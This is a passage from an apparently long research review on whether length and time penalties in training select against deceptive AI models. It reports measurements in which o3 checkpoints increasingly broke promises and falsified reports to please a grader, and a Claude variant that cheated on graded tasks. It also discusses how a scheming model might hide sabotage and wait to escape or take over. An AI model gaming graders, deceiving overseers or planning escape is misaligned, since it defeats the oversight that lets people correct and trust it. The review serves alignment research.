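which is the same as minimising its negative. The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and the standard deviation s come from the model's correct responses to the same question, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.9, one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85, and one that is a standard deviation shorter about 0.95.

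The coefficient α sets how much accuracy can be traded for using fewer tokens. When α is 0.2, every correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1, so giving up more than a fifth of the correct answers always lowers the total reward. α differs slightly from the exchange rate λ of a mixed prior, because a length penalty can also favour a program that fits the data worse.

Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting where the model can choose its responses to each question independently of all the others. The best policy in that setting is to give the shortest correct response to every question, which is normally just the answer. This policy is a lookup table, and the theorem does not guarantee accuracy on new questions.

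The actual training was far from that optimum. It lasted 100 steps with 32 questions each, drawn from a set of 3,200, so the model saw each question about once and had little opportunity to memorise the answers. Good results from such a short run are weak evidence about what stronger or longer pressure would do.

The pressure towards short responses may also differ in strength from what developers intended, because many training methods divide rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses. If every response in the group is correct and the rewards are evenly spread between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response gets a score of √3 whatever α is. Arora and Zanette found that dividing rewards in this way made both length and accuracy drop sharply, so they left the division out.

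### Looped networks on longer problems

A looped network uses the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can change its running time without changing its number of parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares a 12-layer language model that runs twice with an ordinary 24-layer model. Both do the same amount of computation, but the looped model has half the parameters. It was worse at predicting text and at tasks that depend on memory, but better at mathematical problems, where it scored 34.3 against 29.3. Halving the parameters at equal computation thus shifted the model from memory towards reasoning. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) cautions that such comparisons keep the number of loops fixed and don't show whether extra loops help a model solve harder problems than those in training.

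In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested longer problems. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the network has to predict who ends up with which colour. Training used 2 to 10 swaps. The looped network ran its layers once for each swap, while the ordinary ones had a fixed number of layers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each network got all five colours right.

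| Network | 11 to 19 swaps | 20 to 40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, looped | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Seven layers, fixed | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Four wider layers, looped | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Twelve wider layers, fixed | 38.1 | 0.0 |

The one-layer looped network and the seven-layer network were both perfect on 2 to 10 swaps and used similar amounts of computation. On 19 swaps, the looped network ran its layer 19 times while the seven-layer network still ran only seven layers, so some of the looped network's advantage comes from extra time. None of the networks did much better than chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

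The fixed networks fail much as an unrolled loop does, but they can't be lookup tables, because ten possible swaps make ten billion sequences of ten swaps, far too many for such small networks to store. Looping didn't guarantee that a network would learn a general method either. When Jung and colleagues also gave the one-layer looped network the absolute position of each swap, its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6 to 18 per cent, although it had just as much time.

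Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, come closer to a test of time pressure. They trained looped three-layer networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, using 10, 15 or 20 loops, and tested them on numbers of up to 60 digits. On average, the networks trained with more loops handled longer numbers. They scored each network on its best answer over a wide range of loop counts, so the difference came from what the networks had learned and not just from a shortage of steps in the test.

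This agrees with the prediction that less time produces a narrower method. But there are about 275 billion pairs of 19-digit binary numbers, so again the narrower method can't be a full table. Kuo and colleagues set the number of loops in advance instead of penalising each one. More loops also made the results less predictable, and networks that did equally well on short numbers differed widely on long ones. Varying the number of loops at random during training reduced these differences. An ordinary 60-layer network, which does as much computation as 20 loops, failed soon after 20 digits, so time alone isn't enough to produce a broader method.

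*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also finds that training time matters. Its models could solve problems needing more reasoning steps than those in training by running more loops in the test, but only if they had trained with more than four loops. Too many loops made the answers worse. According to *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026), researchers had seen both effects in other recurrent networks by 2022. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves limits on how far one simplified model can extrapolate, and traces its eventual failure to the same learned rule that makes the extra loops useful.

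There is less evidence of this benefit in large-scale training. *ARLoop* (2026) trained language models with up to four loops and tested them with up to eight. Prediction didn't improve after the fourth loop, even when the researchers trained the extra parameters the new loops needed.

Longer problems also need more steps and have longer inputs, and either can make them harder. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) separates the two by increasing the number of steps while keeping the input the same size, for instance with Sudoku grids that have more empty squares. The swap and addition experiments don't separate them, so some of their failures may come from unfamiliar input lengths, which have little to do with running time.

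### Length penalties on harder and unfamiliar problems

On familiar kinds of problem, moderate length penalties reduce accuracy only slightly. With α = 0.1, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model shortened its responses on a standard set of maths problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lost one percentage point of accuracy. With α = 0.2, its responses on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and it lost two points. The same α saved 77 per cent of tokens on school-level problems but only 22 per cent on AIME, compared with training without a penalty. The model therefore adjusted the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, which we would not expect from a table of answers.

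Penalising long reasoning can improve accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with penalties of different strengths and often found the highest accuracy at a medium length. One model solved 24.7 per cent of AIME problems using about 6,600 tokens with a penalty, and 19.5 per cent using over 12,000 tokens without one. With longer reasoning, the model's most common answer was right more often, but its individual answers varied more. The best penalty strength differed between models and methods, so developers face much the same difficulty as in choosing λ.

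A harsh length penalty can make a model much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) subtracts 0.005 from the reward for every token a small model writes. Within 50 training steps, the model's responses to school maths problems shrank from 78 tokens to 29 and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. Its score under the penalty still improved, since average accuracy minus the token penalty rose from about 0.15 to 0.21.

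Accuracy fell from 15.3 to 8.1 per cent on a harder set unlike the training data, and from 97.8 to 83.9 per cent on a set that overlapped with earlier training. It seems more likely that the model no longer had room to do the calculations than that it had switched to stored answers. Memorisation could explain the first drop, but it should have preserved the score on familiar problems.

Penalising length often reduces accuracy most on harder problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares the same model with and without a fixed length penalty on five benchmarks. The penalty cut average length from 5,726 tokens to 2,250 and average accuracy from 52.5 to 49.1 per cent. Accuracy fell by two points on the benchmark where it had been highest, and by more than seven on one where it had been 32.5 per cent, but it did not fall on another hard benchmark.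 *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) proposes scaling the penalty to the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, so that a problem the model always solves carries eight times the penalty per token of one it solves once in eight attempts.

The most informative results on memorisation come from models trained with a length penalty in one subject and then tested on others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths alone, penalising a response only if all eight attempts at the problem were correct and the response was longer than the median.

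| Benchmark | Subject | Change in length | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition maths | −31.7% | −1.7 |
| MATH500 | maths | −41.6% | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | −34.8% | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | general knowledge | −33.4% | +1.1 |
| IFEval | following instructions | −22.8% | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | −31.8% | +3.7 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | −22.1% | −1.3 |

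The model also saved tokens on programming, which it could not have done by storing answers to maths problems. It seems to have learned to leave out unnecessary reasoning in general. The gain in programming is partly an artefact, because about 18 per cent of its programs had previously been too long to finish within the limit. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) also reports shorter and more accurate programming after training on maths alone.

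Other methods transfer less well. *Hint Tuning* (2026) finds that its models keep their accuracy on programming and science problems but return to longer reasoning on them. Using the prompt to impose a short reasoning limit lowered accuracy in science. Being able to reason for longer on an unfamiliar problem gives a model some protection, which a fixed limit removes.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage comes from the limit itself. Li and colleagues found that cutting responses off at a set length made training unstable and destroyed performance. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blame poor optimisation. With a better training procedure, they used the same kind of cut-off to shorten responses by over 70 per cent and beat the accuracy of earlier methods. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a reward for short answers worked at first, but the average length then rose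 again as the model's wrong answers grew longer. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) penalises internal reasoning steps instead of written tokens and applies the penalty only to correct answers, but accuracy could still fall.

More reasoning doesn't always improve generalisation. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to judge logical statements whose proofs had a limited length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Models that wrote out their reasoning did well when the proofs were broad and shallow. On narrow, deep proofs they did worse than models that answered directly, even though extra steps should be most useful for deep proofs.

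## 2023 to 2026: Whether time pressure counts against deception in trained models

A length penalty can make a model write less with little loss of accuracy, but it discourages deception only if a deceptive model needs noticeably more computation than an honest one. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith roughly estimated this difference for a large neural network. He concluded that the extra reasoning probably hurts a deceptive model more than its simpler goal helps it, though both effects might be too small to matter.

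### What a deceptive model has to work out

Carlsmith separates three kinds of extra reasoning. A deceptive model has to reason from what it wants later to the decision to do well in training. It has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over. It may also try to improve its chances before then, for example by putting hidden weaknesses in the code it writes, in which case it has to plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught.

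People who worry most about deceptive models tend to think all this would be easy for a capable one. Carlsmith finds that plausible for the initial decision. He finds it less plausible for the checking, at least if the model is only somewhat better than people, and even less so for the sabotage. A Manhattan Project spy who only pretended to be loyal could do the same work as everyone else, but a saboteur also had to hide the damage.

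A deceptive model does not have to sabotage its work. It can save the computation sabotage would take by behaving perfectly until it sees a very clear opportunity. By then it may have done a lot of useful safety work, so time pressure might make some deceptive models less dangerous without removing them.

Lies also take work to maintain. An innocent person asked about the night of a murder can simply remember it, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent. Carlsmith expects this extra work to matter most when computation is scarce, and least when the deceiver is far more capable than the people checking.

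### Ten steps against a million parameters

Carlsmith considers a network of 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. He supposes that deciding to do well in training takes at least ten steps, and that the model can't start on the task until it has decided. The decision then uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. His upper estimate is that a simpler goal saves a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001 per cent. He thinks it would be strange if this saving outweighed the extra computation.

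But comparing percentages assumes an exchange rate between steps and parameters. If one per cent of the steps matters as much as one per cent of the parameters, each step is worth 100 million parameters. The deceptive model saves a million parameters but takes ten extra steps, so the honest model wins as long as a step is worth more than 100,000 parameters. Carlsmith's conclusion would therefore still hold if the true rate were several hundred times lower than he assumes. But the calculation doesn't show what the rate is in real training.

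Carlsmith also gives a much lower estimate of the saving, which counts only the parameters needed to point a goal at one concept instead of another. If the model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to give each one a different label. At one parameter per bit, an easier label then saves at most about 50 parameters, and the honest model wins if a step is worth more than five parameters. If the reasoning behind the deception takes more than 50 parameters to encode, which seems likely, the deceptive model is both slower and longer, so the honest one wins however many parameters a step is worth.

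The simplicity argument also implies, oddly, that if training selected strongly for simple goals and the order of events didn't matter, it should produce models with the simplest long-term goal available. That might be to maximise the amount of hydrogen, even if training had only involved gold coins. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen, partly because he doubts that the order of events can be ignored.

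Carlsmith also mentions that deceptive models might do worse work because their motivation is indirect. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the pay so that he can make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first, whose habits and tastes all concern bricks. He gives this argument little weight, since people with purely instrumental motives often do very well.

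All these differences are small, so they matter only if training optimises hard enough to respond to them. Other factors, such as how much room the model has for written reasoning or how early developers stop training, could easily outweigh a difference of 0.1 per cent. Carlsmith finds none of the arguments about finished models very strong. He takes most seriously a loose version of the counting argument, that many different deceptive models would perform well, but says it mainly makes him less sure which kind of model training favours.

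### Networks of fixed size and running time

In 2024, Hubinger and a critic argued about whether counting arguments give any reason to expect deceptive models. The critic objected that priors over programs are irrelevant to deep learning, because developers fix a network's size and running time before training. The critic also thought Hubinger should have paid more attention to research on how real networks generalise.

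Hubinger answered that restricting the theory to algorithms of a fixed size was trivial, and that he usually did so. The critic couldn't see how and asked for an example. Hubinger also said that he spent much of his time on evidence about real networks. Most of his published formal work was about the imitator and the translator, because deception was much harder to analyse. He had also turned to experiments, including *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained models to hide bad behaviour and then tried to remove that behaviour.

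A fixed-size version of a simplicity prior isn't hard to construct. The prior probability of each function is the share of a network's random weight settings that compute it, so a function that constrains fewer weights is more probable. If the honest model has to fix 50 more bits of its weights than the deceptive one, it has 2^50 times fewer settings and is less probable by the same factor. This method does not penalise running time, so the critic was right about speed priors, if a speed prior means a direct penalty on time, but the objection to simplicity priors is much weaker.

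Time can still matter in such a network because the number of layers is limited. If the task needs all 10,000 steps, a model that uses ten of them to decide whether to behave will do the task slightly worse. Carlsmith allows for this when he distinguishes effects that reduce reward from biases in training that apply regardless of reward. The pressure against deception disappears if the task needs only 9,000 steps, since the deceptive model can use the spare ones. It also disappears if the model can reason about training and work on the task in parallel, a possibility Carlsmith credits to Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher.

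Extra time can also require extra length, because each layer in an ordinary network has its own weights, and every additional step of reasoning uses weights that could have done something else. In this respect the network resembles a circuit, in which each operation needs its own gates. Training that penalises large weights would somewhat discourage the extra reasoning. But one commenter suspected that Hubinger's 2019 argument about small circuits could be adapted to small weights, in which case the penalty might not carry over to a search inside the model.

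### Models that choose how long to reason

The objection from fixed running time applies much less to reasoning models. Each token they write takes another pass through the network, so by Carlsmith's figures, a 10,000-token response takes up to 100 million sequential steps. Every pass uses the same weights, so longer reasoning doesn't need more parameters.

Carlsmith warned that his calculation might not apply to models that process information repeatedly or remember earlier conclusions. The result depends on how often the model has to decide to do well.

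| When the model decides | Extra steps in 10,000 tokens | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|
| In every pass | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Once, then remembers | 10 | 0.00001% |

If the model decides only once, the share of its computation spent on deception falls below the 0.0001 per cent of parameters that a simpler goal might save. Comparing percentages as Carlsmith did would then favour the deceptive model by a factor of ten. If the simpler goal saved only 50 parameters, his lower estimate, the comparison would favour the honest model by a factor of 2,000. Repeated checks for a chance to escape would increase the share of computation spent on deception.

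If the model writes down its deliberations, a length penalty applies to them. Suppose they add 50 tokens to a response, and the lengths of correct responses have a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens. Under Arora and Zanette's penalty with α = 0.2, the reward for a correct response of average length falls from 0.9 to about 0.8992. A deceptive model could make up the loss by getting about one more answer right per thousand.

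Small differences in reward can add up over a long training run. As a simple model, suppose each training step multiplies the probability of a response by e to the power of its reward. The odds of a deceptive response against an equally accurate honest one then halve about every 830 steps. If all the responses in a group are correct, dividing rewards by their standard deviation makes the effect more than 20 times stronger, and the odds halve in about 35 steps. If half of them are wrong, the standard deviation is about ten times larger, so the effect is about ten times weaker. The pressure against deception is therefore weakest on tasks the model finds hard.

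A length penalty also counts only tokens, so it doesn't penalise a deceptive model that does its ten steps of deliberation inside the network and then writes exactly what an honest model would write. The penalty may just move the deliberation out of the text.

Carlsmith suggests combining time pressure with other measures, such as making models plan in text that people can read and setting traps that take more thought to detect. He thinks these would be fairly easy to introduce, but it is harder to keep them from making the models much less useful, and he admits that some come close to using less capable models. But if he is right that the extra reasoning deception requires matters much more than the simplicity of its goal, even a modest preference for speed might be enough.

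### What reinforcement learning makes more common

Some research from 2026 approaches selection differently. Instead of comparing finished programs, it follows how common a trait becomes during reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model's outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training changes only how often existing responses occur, and not the responses themselves, the equation is

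change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

where z measures a trait of a response and w is the factor by which training changes the frequency of that response. The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to become more frequent. The trait doesn't have to cause the reward.

The paper illustrates this with a small artificial policy. The reward depends on a hidden measure of each action's quality and not directly on the trait, but the trait is correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no response has the trait to begin with, training can't make it more common, even if responses with the trait would earn a high reward.

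For deception, this means a time penalty is only one part of the covariance. It lowers the reward for responses that contain extra reasoning, but if models that think a lot about their training are also better at guessing what earns a high score, deceptive responses could still become more common. In the example above, an advantage of one correct answer in a thousand was enough to cancel the penalty.

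Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures in general, not time penalties in particular. The team checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

*Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes models more likely to reason about reward. In its mathematical toy model, such reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough. The diversity required plots as a roughly straight line against the initial probability of such reasoning on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor each time.

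Diverse data are the main remedy for memorisation, since they lengthen a lookup table but not a general rule. Likewise, a model that relies on habits specific to one environment needs more of them as variety increases, but a general policy of finding out what the grader wants need not grow. This is a problem for mixed priors, because developers who add variety to prevent memorisation may also favour models that reason about how they are scored. A time penalty would have to be strong enough to offset this effect.

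The preference for simplicity may weaken as training continues. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, where regret is how much less reward a policy gets than the best possible one. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while complexity rose. Complexity here means roughly how precisely the weights have to be set, so it doesn't include running time. If large models behave the same way, training would favour a deceptive model for its simpler goal only until it found an honest model that got more reward.

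### Reward-seeking in o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements of a related trait, reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, usually an automated process.

A reward-seeking model may or may not be deceptive. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake counts as honest in the debate about speed priors, because its goal fits the training objective, though it may generalise very badly. A model that wants approval only to protect some other goal is deceptive. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking and scheming as separate kinds of misalignment with different risks.

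A deceptive model is hard to distinguish by running time from a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake. Both have to work out what the grader wants, so the deceptive model is slower only by the time it takes to decide that approval is useful and to look for a chance to stop seeking it. An honest model that pursues the task directly would save much more time, because it doesn't have to work out what the grader wants.

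Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader usually does the same thing as one that follows its developers. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used list comprehensions showed whose preference the model followed. The documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it.

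To check the method, they built three models, each built to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other evaluations, the model built to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that didn't include safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

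Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The researchers measured how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
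|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The method also gave higher scores to models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

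Thinking about the grader takes computation, but o3's tendency to follow the grader still grew during training, so any pressure to save computation was too weak to stop the trend. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run, not runs with different time penalties, so their results can't show whether a penalty would have slowed the increase. They also tested whether longer reasoning explained the result by giving later checkpoints more chance to recall the documents, and found that it didn't adequately explain the change.

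The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone isn't always enough to produce the trend.

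Training can also produce motives that depend heavily on the setting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused as firmly as the ordinary version to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It stopped refusing when the prompt included a notice that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A deceptive model would do the opposite, behaving well when it expected a grade and badly when it thought the grading was over.

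Højmark and colleagues' method could be part of a direct test of speed priors. Researchers would continue training from one checkpoint with several length penalties and compare the resulting models at equal accuracy. They would also need to convince some copies that grading had ended permanently, because a model that seeks approval only to protect another goal would then have no reason to keep seeking approval. The length penalty could distort the measurement. A model that reasons less has less chance to recall what the documents said about the grader, so it might appear less reward-seeking even if its goals hadn't changed.
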